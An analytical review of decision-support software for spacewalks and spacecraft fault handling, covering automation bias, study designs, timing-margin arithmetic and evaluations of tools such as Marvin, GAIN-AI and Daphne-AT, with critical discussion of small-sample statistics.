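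Many trials decide at random, for each decision, whether the person gets help. People therefore make their unassisted decisions after having used the software, and their assisted decisions after having used it only part of the time. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error in a simple model of growing automation bias, in which people increasingly agree with the software whether it is right or wrong. If the software is right 90% of the time, each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy (0.9 − 0.1). If constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 points, it therefore adds 16 points of accuracy. People who get help on half their decisions would develop only half the increase in agreement, which adds 8 points. A long trial would therefore understate the benefit of constant use by 8 points.

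In that model, automation bias improves average accuracy because the software is usually right. But the model counts all errors equally. A plant operator does not benefit from accepting more good advice on routine faults if they also accept one piece of advice that causes an explosion.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an alternative, the stepped double wedge. Some people always have the software, some never do, some start using it at different times and some stop at different times. Comparing these groups at each point gives all four effects. Five time periods produce ten different schedules, so the design needs at least ten people, and far more for useful precision. In their simulations of automation bias with a strong habit, the design needed about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. With a weak habit, it needed about 3,700.

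No space agency has that many astronauts. The design also assumes that participants do not influence one another, which is unrealistic for a control-room crew, so researchers might have to assign whole crews or sites. A small team could use part of the idea by testing the same operators in the first week, again after two months, and then once more with the software switched off. Without a comparison group, the team could not separate the software's effects from ordinary gains in experience, but it could detect a large loss of skill.

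### The value and limits of small studies

The great advantage of small controlled studies over experience in service is that different people face the same fault, with and without the tool. An accident can't be rerun with better software. Small studies are also good at exposing common flaws. If a confusing display misleads 30% of users, a study of 12 people has a 99% chance of including at least one person it misleads, but the chance falls to 11% if the display misleads only 1% of users. For the same reason, a study in which none of the 12 people makes a serious error is weak evidence of safety, because the true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

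A small sample is less of a problem when the profession is small. Six pilots may be a fair share of a company's workforce, and a dozen astronauts a fair share of a corps. If the participants are the people who will use the tool, there is less need to generalise the results to anyone else.

Researchers generalise across faults as well as people, but the usual statistics account only for variation among people. In a study with two planted leaks, the software may happen to suit both leaks but do badly on a slow leak behind a panel or on a broken gauge. Testing 50 people instead of 12 on the same two leaks would make the average more precise but would not reduce this risk. A team with limited simulator time may therefore learn more by testing 12 people on a wider range of faults.

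## Decision support for spacewalks

On a space station spacewalk, the astronauts outside follow a detailed script, and mission control makes almost every decision about changing it. Cameron Pittman, the engineer who programmed Marvin, describes this arrangement in Hurtling through Space's *Marvin* (2018). Controllers on the ground track the schedule, task progress and suit readings. The intravehicular (IV) crew member, who stays inside, mainly operates the robotic arm and watches the airlock systems. NASA may spend years preparing for a single repair. When one particle detector was failing, NASA built a full-size copy that crews could practise on underwater, because the detector's cooling pumps were never designed to be replaced.

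Significant incidents occurred in 28% of spacewalks up to July 2016, or about 109 of 391, according to a figure that Miller and Feigh take from earlier work by Packham and Stockton. Miller and Feigh write that specialists on Earth had to step in at once in these cases, but Pittman quotes a broader description from Miller's doctoral thesis, which covers injuries, early endings, and equipment and operational problems. A crew might need little help to end a spacewalk early, so the share of spacewalks in which the crew could not have coped alone may be lower than 28%.

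### How delay moves work to the crew

Mars is about 55 million kilometres from Earth at its closest and 400 million at its farthest, according to *Information Flow Model of Human Extravehicular Activity Operations* (Miller, 2015). Radio signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes between 3 and 22 minutes each way. Slightly narrower ranges, such as 4 to 20 minutes, are also common. A crew must wait at least twice the one-way delay for an answer to a question.

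| Where the crew is | One-way delay | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, Apollo | About 1.25 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Lunar south pole, Artemis | 5 to 14 seconds | 10 to 28 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |

Distance explains only a little over a second of the delay at the lunar south pole. The rest presumably comes from relaying and processing the signal. Even a delay of seconds matters because, according to Elston and colleagues, most of the talk between Apollo's moonwalkers and the people supporting them was questions and answers. A crew that asked 30 questions an hour and stopped work for 20 seconds each time would lose 10 minutes an hour.

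In analogue missions with a communication delay, crews and ground teams preferred text to voice and found delayed voice unacceptable. Having an intravehicular (IV) crew member relay messages between the ground and the people outside reduced the workload of those outside. Some researchers want two people in this role, one of them handling only the science, but this would occupy an entire four-person crew whenever two people were outside.

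A delay also makes it harder for a team to focus on the same thing at once. Elston and colleagues cite analogue studies in which delays of 30 seconds or more harmed team performance partly for this reason, though experience with the task and clear communication reduced the effect. The delay at the lunar south pole is shorter, so the finding applies more directly to Mars.

Pittman and Miller hypothesized that the crew could work safely without live help if an IV crew member knew as much about the spacewalk as the ground does. That person would be doing a job that dozens of specialists now share. Software can fairly easily give one person the specialists' data, but giving that person their judgement is much harder.

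### Counting the spare minutes

The IV crew member's central calculation is how much spare time the spacewalkers have. Suppose their suits have 192 minutes of life support left, the remaining tasks need 120, the walk back needs 30, and the rules require a reserve of 30. With these illustrative figures:

Margin = 192 − 120 − 30 − 30 = 12 minutes

If one task runs 15 minutes over, the margin falls to −3 minutes. The crew must then cut at least 3 minutes of work or use some of the reserve. Few tasks are that short, so the IV crew member might have to drop a 10-minute sampling stop, which would bring the margin back up to 7 minutes.

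The margin stays the same as long as the crew keeps to the plan. After 40 minutes of work on schedule, it is still 152 − 80 − 30 − 30 = 12. A falling margin is therefore an early sign of trouble, unlike a falling oxygen reading, which occurs on every spacewalk.

Late tasks are only one of the things that can reduce the margin:

- Moving to a worksite 10 minutes farther from the airlock costs 20 minutes, because the crew has to walk the extra distance both ways.
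- If the crew uses oxygen a fifth faster than planned, the 192 minutes shrink to 160 and the margin to −20.
- If the second spacewalker has only 185 minutes left, the margin for the pair is 5, since they return together.

Each suit also carries a battery and other supplies, and whichever will run out first sets the limit. The arithmetic is simple, but on paper it is hard to keep every figure up to date while talking to two people who are busy with something else.

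Apollo's records suggest that a spacewalk's planned timeline and estimated use of supplies are both likely to be wrong. *Operational Assessment of Apollo Lunar Surface Extravehicular Activity* compares the planned and actual timelines of 11 moonwalks from Apollo 14 to 17, along with the crews' use of oxygen and other supplies. According to Georgia Tech, where some of the researchers worked, activities took longer than planned on nearly every moonwalk. Crews were at times an hour behind and sometimes skipped tasks to catch up. They lost most of that time walking or driving across the surface, and only the first moonwalk of Apollo 15 finished early. NASA's estimates of consumption were also as much as 20% too low. Both kinds of error leave crews with less margin, and a slow, strenuous walk causes both.

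Communication delay makes the margin hard to manage from Earth. When Mars is at its farthest, a reply takes at least 44 minutes. A crew that stopped to wait for one would use up the entire 42 minutes of margin and reserve combined, unless it dropped some tasks.

### Marvin against paper

The Marvin study tested whether software could help one person keep up with this calculation. A participant sat at the IV workstation and supported two stand-in astronauts, while a researcher ran the simulation. Some of the conversation followed a script so that every participant received certain information at a set point. Participants could talk to the astronauts without delay but could reach mission control only by text, with a simulated delay of five minutes each way. A reply would have taken at least ten minutes, which is most of the margin in the example above.

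Pittman wrote the software for both workstations. The baseline represented what NASA could send to Mars immediately, with life support readings on a screen and the timeline and procedures on paper. With the baseline, the participant had to combine information from several places, whereas Marvin combined it and did the arithmetic.

The participants, whom Pittman describes as doctoral students, were new to spacewalks. Miller and Feigh thought novices were suitable because nobody has yet defined the job on Mars. They spent as long training each participant as testing them.

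Feigh and colleagues report significant differences in Marvin's favour on nearly all measures of performance. Sixty-four percent of participants rated the baseline only "slightly" effective at helping them manage tasks, whereas participants rated Marvin "very" or "extremely" effective in several areas of timeline and life support management. They especially liked being able to tick off steps instead of doing mental arithmetic.

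The ratings are weaker evidence than the performance results, because participants could easily tell which workstation was new. But Feigh and colleagues do not give the number of participants or the size of any difference. Readers can't tell from statistical significance whether participants with paper misjudged the margin by one minute, which would rarely matter, or by ten, which could lead them to approve an unsafe plan.

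The study compared two whole packages, so it cannot show which part of Marvin helped. The participants' comments suggest that the automatic arithmetic mattered most. If so, a paper timeline and a simple calculator to work out the margin might provide much of the benefit.

It is also unclear how much an experienced operator would gain. An astronaut on the way to Mars would probably have far more training than the students but less practice at this particular job than a flight controller.

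The published results also don't cover what happens when Marvin's data is wrong. If the operator forgets to tick off a 15-minute step that the crew has finished, the software still counts those 15 minutes as remaining work. A margin of 12 minutes then appears as −3, and the operator may cancel a task unnecessarily. Ticking off a step too early is more dangerous, because it makes the margin look larger than it is. A participant doing the sums by hand can make the same mistakes, but may be more likely to question a total they worked out themselves.

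*Decision Support System Development for Human Extravehicular Activity* (Miller, 2017) presents the study as evidence that the requirements were valid and that the design met them. The second claim is better supported, because people doing well with a tool is evidence that it meets its requirements but does not establish that the requirements were complete.

NASA rates a technology's readiness for flight on a nine-level scale. NASA's official record of the research project that produced Marvin, *Decision Support System Development for Human Extravehicular Activity*, lists the project at level 2 when it began in 2013 and level 3 when it finished in 2017. Level 3 means that the central idea has worked in a laboratory. The team also took prototypes to the NEEMO and BASALT analogue missions. Elston and colleagues note that this early fieldwork aimed to develop requirements rather than evaluate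 particular designs, so it adds little evidence on performance.

### The software NASA uses

Miller and Pittman later helped build the software that NASA's spacewalk controllers now use. *Continuing Development and Enabling of Exploration Mission Systems Software* (Miller, Charney and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for it with Apollo 17. Staff on the ground took Polaroid photographs of the television picture from the Moon, assembled them into panoramas and compared these with maps to estimate where the crew was. They then moved icons by hand on a map that an overhead projector displayed to the rest of the team.

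| Tool | What it does | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Maestro | Sets out each person's steps minute by minute and compares planned with actual time | Flight controllers, on station spacewalks |
| AEGIS | Maps routes and stops, estimates how long they will take and shows which scientific goals they serve | Flight controllers planning Artemis moonwalks |
| CODA | Lines up video, audio, telemetry, maps and timelines so that people can replay any moment | Ground teams, including those who report faults on the station |
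| Talky Bot | Transcribes voice channels as people speak and translates them into English | Flight controllers, daily since late 2024 |
| Playbook | Shows the schedule and carries delayed messages | Crews and ground teams in analogue missions and station experiments |

Maestro does part of the margin calculation by showing how far the crew has departed from the plan. It can also track which steps depend on others, so a controller who moves one step can see which others have to move. AEGIS shows the geography, and people choose the route. CODA is mostly for use after the event. It helps people reconstruct what happened, as investigators had to do after water leaked into an astronaut's helmet in 2013.

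Ground controllers listen to several voice channels at once and sometimes talk on one of them. Talky Bot transcribes the channels so that controllers can look up anything they missed. The transcript can contain errors, so they can also replay the audio behind any line of text. This is a sensible safeguard, but it helps only if the controller has a reason to doubt the text.

AEGIS was a field-test prototype in 2022 and became the main tool for planning Artemis moonwalks within three years. Talky Bot went from a prototype to daily use in about a year, and Miller and colleagues attribute this quick adoption to strong demand from flight directors. Demand from experts is good evidence that a tool saves them trouble, but much weaker evidence that it reduces their errors, because nobody can compare the same spacewalk with and without the tool.

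The main users are still on the ground. Miller and colleagues describe versions for crews as the next step, and want crew and ground to be able to edit the same plan at the same time. That could work on the Moon, but not on Mars, because of the communication delay. For example, a crew might delete a sampling stop while controllers, working from a 20-minute-old copy of the plan, move it to a later time. When the controllers' change arrives, the software needs a rule for which change to keep. If the rule favoured the latest message, it could restore a task that the crew had dropped to save oxygen.

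In simulated spacewalks on the BASALT lava fields, the intravehicular (IV) crew member and the ground team exchanged text, pictures and files through Playbook's message log, and the people outside could read the messages on a wrist display. Astronauts can also use Playbook to reschedule their own work inside a spacecraft, which is a separate problem from running a spacewalk.

### Planning a route

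Apollo crews lost most of their time while travelling, so a good route can protect the margin. An early tool, PATH (Planetary Aid for Traversing Humans), let planners draw and adjust a path using a terrain map that also showed conditions such as the low sun at the lunar south pole. Its developers also studied how much of the planning to automate, including when a crew had to find a new route partway through a walk.

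Elston and colleagues summarise a finding that operators performed better as the software took over more of the route planning, but their situation awareness fell. They regard this as a sign of complacency, meaning that operators trusted the automation too much.

Complacency is only one possible explanation. Another is that operators learn less about the terrain when they don't work out the route themselves. Drawing a route requires them to look at the slopes and reject some alternatives, but even a sceptical operator can skip that work when the software supplies a finished route. If this is the cause, telling operators to be more careful would not help much, but asking them to choose between two or three routes might. Consistent with this, later studies found that operators wanted to compare paths and see how the results changed when they altered an assumption.

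Elston and colleagues describe the loss of awareness as offsetting the gain in performance, but whether it does depends on how often plans fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated planning saves 5 minutes on every walk, but on one walk in ten an obstacle blocks the route and the less aware operator takes 20 minutes longer to find another way. The average saving is still 3 minutes (5 − 0.1 × 20). On the walk with the obstacle, however, the crew loses 15 minutes overall, which turns a 12-minute margin into a 3-minute shortfall. Average times alone would make the automation look better, even though the crew is in danger only on the walks where the automation loses time.

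SEXTANT, PATH's successor, can search for the route with the shortest distance, the shortest time or the lowest physical effort, and these may be three different routes. In an invented example, the direct path over a ridge is 900 metres long, takes 34 minutes and burns 230 kilocalories. A firm track around the ridge is 1,300 metres long and takes 26 minutes, but walking it at a brisk pace burns 200 kilocalories. A gentle detour of 1,500 metres takes 30 minutes and burns 170 kilocalories. An operator might want the track when daylight is short and the detour when oxygen is short. SEXTANT treated the three goals separately, and Elston and colleagues recommend that future tools weigh several together. A combined score would save the operator from comparing routes but could also hide which goal was sacrificed.

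On BASALT, the ground team planned routes in a mapping tool called xGDS and activities in Playbook, but the two tools did not share plans. If somebody moved a worksite on the map, a person had to notice the change in walking time and update the schedule in Playbook. Elston and colleagues also found few published attempts to connect route planning with live readings of oxygen use and physical exertion. Without that connection, the IV crew member still has to put together the most important parts of the margin calculation.

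Newer designs concentrate on guidance during the walk. Wu, Hwang and Bietz, in *NEREUS*, propose a system that adapts the route as astronauts cross the lunar surface. The PATH result suggests testing whether people following a changing route know even less about the ground around them than they would with a fixed automated route, since they would need that knowledge if the guidance failed.

### Displays and workload for the people outside

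Spacewalkers themselves have had little digital help. Shuttle astronauts tested an electronic cuff checklist four times in space, but NASA never adopted it, probably because it offered little advantage over paper at the time. In early experiments with displays inside the helmet, people finished tasks faster and needed less spoken help. At the Moon's south pole, where the sun stays low, such a display would have to remain readable against both glare and deep shadow.

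In *Human Systems Integration of an Extravehicular Activity Space Suit Augmented Reality Display*, Mitra (2018) tested an augmented reality display on a prototype spacesuit. Twenty-one military pilots and other personnel searched the display for information and followed its instructions for tasks that required dexterity, in bright light and against a cluttered background. These conditions were closer to a spacewalk than a desktop test because participants had to read while their hands were busy.

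Adding information to a display can do harm. Gallardo, Doudatcz and colleagues (2026), in *Context Aware AI Assistant and AR Interface for Lunar Extravehicular Activity (EVA)*, cite research in which denser head-up displays made car drivers less aware of things farther away. Drivers are an imperfect comparison for moonwalkers, who move slowly and can stop, but moonwalkers also need to look ahead when they cross rough ground in a helmet that restricts their view.

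A spacewalker's workload is harder to measure than a seated operator's. Steven Anderson, who led the interviews with astronauts and spacewalk experts, has since worked with other researchers to study mental workload during simulated surface spacewalks in virtual reality. Gallardo and colleagues cite that 2026 study when they call high mental workload a documented safety risk. Virtual reality lets researchers give every participant the same terrain and faults, but the participants know they are in no danger.

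*Psychophysiological Monitoring of Crew State for Extravehicular Activity*, a doctoral dissertation, describes an attempt to classify mental workload automatically during a spacewalk task. It used commercial wearable sensors in two studies, one at Virginia Tech and one at NASA's Johnson Space Center. An IV crew member could use the result to decide when to hold back a non-urgent message. But physical exertion, such as walking uphill, could be misclassified as mental overload, so the classifier needs testing with physical and mental demands varied separately.

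### Language-model assistants

Several groups are now building assistants for spacewalks from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes RASAGE, which is meant to reproduce some of mission control's work on board. Separate software agents handle planning, operations, the suit and vehicle systems, and the astronauts' physical condition, each within set limits. The agents draw on a searchable library of procedures and flight rules, which lets the operator trace advice back to a document, and on conventional simulations, which calculate whether a plan is physically possible. The first version used a small language model from Microsoft, a practical choice for a spacecraft with limited computing power.

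RASAGE's developers tried it on a reconstruction of Apollo 14, whose crew became disoriented on an unexpectedly strenuous climb and turned back before reaching the rim of Cone Crater. UC Davis reports that the system could reproduce key functions of mission control and show the sources for its answers. The trial is a reasonable demonstration that the parts work together, but it does not show whether the advice would have helped the crew, because the developers already knew where the crater was and what had gone wrong.

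*EVA-Bench*, also from BXS-Lab, describes a test for language models with 651 tasks based on 84 NASA documents. Of these tasks, 516 are single questions and 135 are whole missions that the model must work through from beginning to end. The nine models tested were good at finding the right procedure but much worse at planning several steps ahead and dealing with the unexpected. Since 79% of the tasks are single questions, a simple average over all of them would overstate how well the models do the harder work.

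Gallardo and colleagues designed GAIN-AI, an assistant for astronauts on the Moon. It gives a language model the procedure, live readings from the suit and surroundings, and a list of faults with the correct response to each. It then turns the model's answer into a series of cards on a head-up display. Each card states a goal, one action and a way to check that the action worked. The team put a check on every card because people under time pressure often skip verification.

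The test of the language model used 111 invented scenarios. Each answer could earn up to 10 points: 3 for detecting the problem, 3 for the correct action, 2 for judging urgency and 2 for putting problems in the right order. "Vehicle errors" are faults in the lunar rover, and "boundary cases" are scenarios with readings very close to a limit.

| Scenarios | Number | Detection (of 3) | Correct action (of 3) | Total (of 10) |
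|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| One fault | 38 | 2.95 | 1.97 | 8.15 |
| Several faults | 30 | 2.73 | 1.83 | 7.73 |
| Boundary cases | 20 | 1.90 | 1.35 | 5.24 |
| Vehicle errors | 11 | 1.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 |

With a single fault, the model earned 98% of the points for detection and 66% of the points for the correct action. With vehicle errors, it earned 58% for detection and 15% for the correct action. Gallardo and colleagues describe detection as stable across the categories, which is hard to reconcile with the last two rows. The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always reported that nothing was wrong would also have earned it.

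The published totals need some caution because the four parts of each score should add up to the total, and some do not. The parts add up to 8.89 for single faults, but the published total is 8.15. For boundary cases, they add up to 6.50 rather than 5.24. Gallardo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The five categories stay in the same order when the parts are added up, so the overall pattern holds despite the doubt about the exact figures.

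Restarting the rover's navigation takes 13 steps in a strict order, and the model lost track of switch positions, indicator colours and timings. It also sometimes rounded a tank pressure that was just past its limit of 3,000 pounds per square inch. Ordinary software can compare a number with a limit or step through a fixed list without making such mistakes, so a safer design would give it those jobs and use the language model to understand the astronaut's question and find the right procedure. RASAGE does something similar when it hands physical calculations to its simulations.

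The model was gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small Google model that the team chose partly for its speed. Much stronger models were available by 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best language models can do. The team has published the scenarios, so anyone can run a newer model on them. The team did not test the model without the procedures and fault list, so the results cannot show how much those materials helped.

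An assistant that detects faults well but often recommends the wrong action could be worse than a plain alarm. With an alarm, the astronaut still has to look up the response. With a card that gives a clear instruction, they may trust the instruction and carry it out because the warning before it was accurate. The verification step might reveal the mistake, but only after the astronaut has acted.

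None of the 111 scenarios involved a person using the display. In May 2026 the team took the complete system, including a glove that recognises hand gestures, to Johnson Space Center, where operators followed its guidance while doing repair tasks. The full results were not yet available when Gallardo and colleagues described GAIN-AI at a conference in July.

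## Decision support for spacecraft faults and crew schedules

Crews on long missions will spend most of their time inside the spacecraft, where a failure in the air or power supply can threaten the whole crew. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, divide the response to such a fault into detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Someone then has to confirm that the spacecraft has recovered, because a repair based on the wrong diagnosis can leave the real fault in place.

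### Who handles a fault

On the International Space Station, specialists on the ground lead every step. Buckland and colleagues expect the crew to take over most of the specialists' work on a mission to Mars.

| Step | On the space station | On the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Specialists on the ground watch the telemetry | The crew and onboard software watch it |
| Diagnose | Engineers propose causes and test them | The crew does this when the problem is urgent |
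| Choose a response | Engineers compare the options, and can send spare parts | The crew chooses, and has to repair more and replace less |
| Do the work | Controllers send commands or guide the crew through each step | The crew works without live guidance |
| Confirm recovery | Controllers check the readings | The crew checks them |

More than 80 specialists, with over 600 years of combined experience of the station's systems, are on duty each day. The crew does not normally see the data these specialists monitor, and controllers sometimes send the station a command to test a theory without the crew knowing. Astronauts carrying out a procedure often pause while controllers check the readings and agree on the next step. Near Mars, such a pause could last 40 minutes or more.

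A new ship may have more urgent, unexplained faults than the station's average of 1.7 a year. Buckland and colleagues put the station's rate at three to four a year when it was new, which would mean two or three on a nine-month trip to Mars. They also report that on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, astronauts relied heavily on mission control to deal with significant faults. NASA's *From Space to Street* outlines a plan in which onboard systems automate as much as is safe, the crew helps with whatever those systems cannot handle, and the ground manages everything that is not urgent.

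### How Daphne-AT works

Daniel Selva's group at Texas A&M University developed Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant, to help astronauts with faults in life support. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, by Selva, Josan and colleagues, describes a program that receives live readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. Daphne-AT then compares the pattern of abnormal readings with the patterns of known faults, lists possible causes, indicates how likely each one is, and retrieves the procedure for fixing them.

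For example, high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity together can mean that the equipment that removes carbon dioxide has failed. A fault that normally raises only carbon dioxide would fit those readings less well and should rank lower.

The facts behind the list come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. It has several hundred entries and links covering components, faults and procedures. The crew can type questions in ordinary language, and recent versions use a language model to interpret them, but most answers still come from the graph, which makes invented answers less likely. A fault that nobody has entered in the graph cannot appear on the list of causes, although the software could still report the abnormal readings.

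Daphne-AT gathers and interprets information, makes recommendations, and leaves every repair to the crew. The order in which it lists possible causes may still influence which one the crew investigates first.

### The laboratory study

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues tested the assistant with 12 people who had backgrounds in science and engineering and an average age of about 25. Each person did one session with the assistant and one without, and had to resolve five life support faults under time pressure in each session. They worked in a three-dimensional computer model of HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions. Without Daphne-AT, they had a manual of about ten pages on the equipment, its typical faults and how to fix them.

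| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without | Difference | Estimated 95% interval | Estimated effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +1.4 | +0.6 to +2.2 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.5 | 66.0 | −20.4 | −32 to −9 | 1.2 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 5.19 | 4.41 | +0.78 | 0.0 to +1.6 | 0.6 |

Josan and colleagues report averages and p-values, but no effect sizes. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The p-value was 0.002 for both faults and workload, and 0.052 for awareness. The last two columns are estimates that assume an ordinary paired t-test. With 12 people, a p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a t statistic of about 4.0, and dividing that by √12 gives an effect of 1.2 standard deviations of the paired difference.

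Participants resolved 82% of the faults with the assistant and 54% without it, and they were also faster with it. These effects are large, but small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects, so the true gain may be smaller. Even the low end of the interval is about one extra fault resolved in every eight.

The finding on awareness is less clear. Josan and colleagues called the SART score "marginally higher" with the assistant, while Texas A&M Engineering, the university's news service, describes the change as not significant. Both descriptions fit a p-value just above 0.05. The interval runs from no gain to twice the observed gain, so the study does not establish that awareness stayed the same. Two of the three SART components did improve, with participants rating the situation as less demanding and their own understanding as better. Since demand overlaps with workload,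 the gain in understanding is better evidence of improved awareness.

In an interview for This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), Selva said that Daphne-AT's answers in the study's experiments were almost always right. Participants who accepted every answer would have done well, so their scores do not measure whether they could have caught a wrong diagnosis.

### The same assistant in simulated missions

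The team then tested Daphne-AT in the real HERA habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. According to Texas A&M Engineering, eight crews of four each spent 45 days there, and the assistant made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults. The participants were engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals.

Selva and colleagues report that in the first of these missions, in late 2021, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked as a group on six more complex faults, split the same way. The team wrote at the time that all its results showed significant improvements, a conclusion it evidently revised after the later missions. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts only 16 participants in four missions. Selva has mentioned two studies in HERA, so the eight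 crews probably come from two series of four missions.

The team does not appear to have published the HERA results in full. The public accounts give no average times or margin of error, so "no significant effect" could mean a difference of a few seconds or a useful time saving hidden by large variation between people. At least five explanations are possible for why the laboratory result did not carry over, and each leads to a different prediction.

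| Explanation | How HERA differed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Crews had weeks with the tool and the equipment, and students had about two hours | Students would gain less from the assistant as they practised |
| Experience | Crews were working professionals | Professionals would gain little even in their first session |
| A better paper aid | Crews had a one-page emergency chart in place of the manual | Students given the chart would also gain little |
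| Easier faults | Crews saw more faults and could come to recognise them | Crews would still gain on complex or unfamiliar faults |
| Low statistical power | Each person handled only three faults alone in each condition | The average would favour the assistant, with a wide margin of error |

Selva attributed part of the difference to training and experience, according to Texas A&M Engineering. These are hard to separate in HERA because the people with the most experience also had the most training. A laboratory study could separate them by giving some students weeks of practice and some professionals only an hour.

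The emergency chart may matter more than either. Selva told This Week in Space that the chart came from space station operations and lists each fault with its pattern of readings and its procedure. Daphne-AT supplies much the same information. A crew member who can find the right row in a few seconds gains little from software that finds it for them, whereas the students had to search ten pages. If this explanation is right, the laboratory study mainly measured the benefit of well-organised information, and NASA could get much of that benefit by printing a chart. This explanation is also the easiest to test, since the team would only have to repeat the laboratory study with the chart in place of the manual.

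Selva's hypothesis is that a chart is enough for simple or recurring faults, and that an assistant becomes useful when nobody knows what is wrong. The group sessions in HERA should provide some evidence, because they used more complex faults. The team has developed scenarios in which one failure causes another or two occur together. If the hypothesis is right, the assistant should have helped more in those sessions than when people worked alone, but the public accounts do not report the two kinds of session separately. Entirely new faults are also a problem for the hypothesis, because Daphne-AT would have no entry for them. The crew would need a program that can reason about how the equipment works as well as match patterns.

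A later experiment gives the hypothesis limited support. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed faults with Daphne's help in two sessions. The software gave only verbal likelihoods for its diagnoses in one session, and numerical likelihoods with detailed reasons in the other. People did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. But everyone had Daphne in both sessions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better with a chart instead.

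Low statistical power is a weaker explanation than one might expect from the small number of crews. If all 32 people worked alone both with and without the assistant, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations. With 16 people, it had the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.75. The laboratory effect on the number of faults resolved was about 1.2, so the study should have detected a benefit of similar size on time. But each person was measured on only three faults per condition, which adds noise, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The group sessions have to be analyzed by crew, and with eight crews the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 or more.

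Distrust is another possibility, but the evidence for it is weak. Josan reports average trust scores of 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 when HERA participants worked alone and 30.60 when they worked in groups. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and solo HERA scores is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Selva noticed that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to use the assistant. At least one of them was also the mission commander, and Selva thought they felt responsible and wanted to keep control.

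### An earlier test with astronauts and flight controllers

An experiment that NASA ran in May and June 2012 suggests that experienced people can benefit from this kind of software. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which astronauts and flight controllers simulated part of a return from an asteroid. A crew of four worked in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat while controllers at eight consoles supported them. They repeated a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, sometimes with no problems and sometimes with several equipment failures or a medical emergency. The one-way communication delay was 1.2, 5, 50 or 300 seconds.

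The teams worked first with tools like those on the space station, meaning voice communication and procedures in static PDF files. They then worked with a new set of tools:

- Text messages supplemented the voice channels, so nobody had to wait ten minutes for the repeat of a sentence they had missed.
- A procedure viewer marked the current step and showed it to both the crew and the ground.
- A warning program called ACAWS diagnosed equipment failures and recommended procedures, much as Daphne-AT does.

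Crew and controllers both generally reported a higher workload as the delay grew, and a lower one with the new tools. When the delay went from 50 seconds to the longest, 300 seconds, the crew's workload rose with the old tools but fell or stayed the same with the new ones. One plausible reason is that the new tools gave the crew a diagnosis and a procedure, so they could carry on without waiting for the ground.

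Every session with the old tools came before those with the new ones, so practice with the schedule may explain part of the improvement. The teams also received all the new tools together, so it is impossible to tell how much ACAWS contributed.

Even so, the 2012 findings about workload do not contradict the HERA finding about time. Experienced crews might resolve faults no faster with an assistant but find the work less tiring, which would still be valuable months into a voyage. HERA participants filled in workload questionnaires, so the team should be able to check this.

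### Crews that plan their own day

A fault also disrupts the crew's schedule. If two astronauts spend the morning repairing an air filter, someone has to move their planned experiment to a time when the equipment is free and make sure nobody loses their exercise session. Planners on the ground do this for each crew member on the station, but a crew near Mars would have to do much of it themselves.

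In *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez (2025) tested whether software aids could help crew members plan schedules. Sixteen crew members in four HERA missions used Playbook, NASA's scheduling tool, to plan one working day for their whole crew. Half of them had extra scheduling aids in the software. The researchers measured how long the planning took and how many times the finished plan broke a scheduling rule, for instance by putting two people on the same exercise machine at once. Participants also filled in NASA-TLX and a standard usability questionnaire.

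People with the aids finished 20% faster and committed 33% fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant. Together, the results are encouraging because they rule out the simple explanation that the aided group saved time by being careless. But with two groups of eight, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Suppose that planning without the aids takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. A true saving of 20% would then be 12 minutes, or 0.8 standard deviations, and a study of this size would find it significant only about a third of the time.

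Karasinski and colleagues reasonably conclude that the aids may reduce errors and improve efficiency. The result justifies a larger study, but it neither establishes the 33% benefit nor shows that the aids do not work. A larger study is hard to arrange in HERA, where each mission has only four people and they take part in many other experiments, including some on sleep deprivation. Researchers could test the same aids on many more people in a laboratory, though the conditions would be less realistic.

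### Assistants tried without a comparison

Several newer assistants have been tried in analogue missions, and one by an astronaut in orbit. These demonstrations can show that a tool runs in the intended setting and that people are willing to use it, but not that it reduced errors or saved time, because nobody did the same tasks without it.

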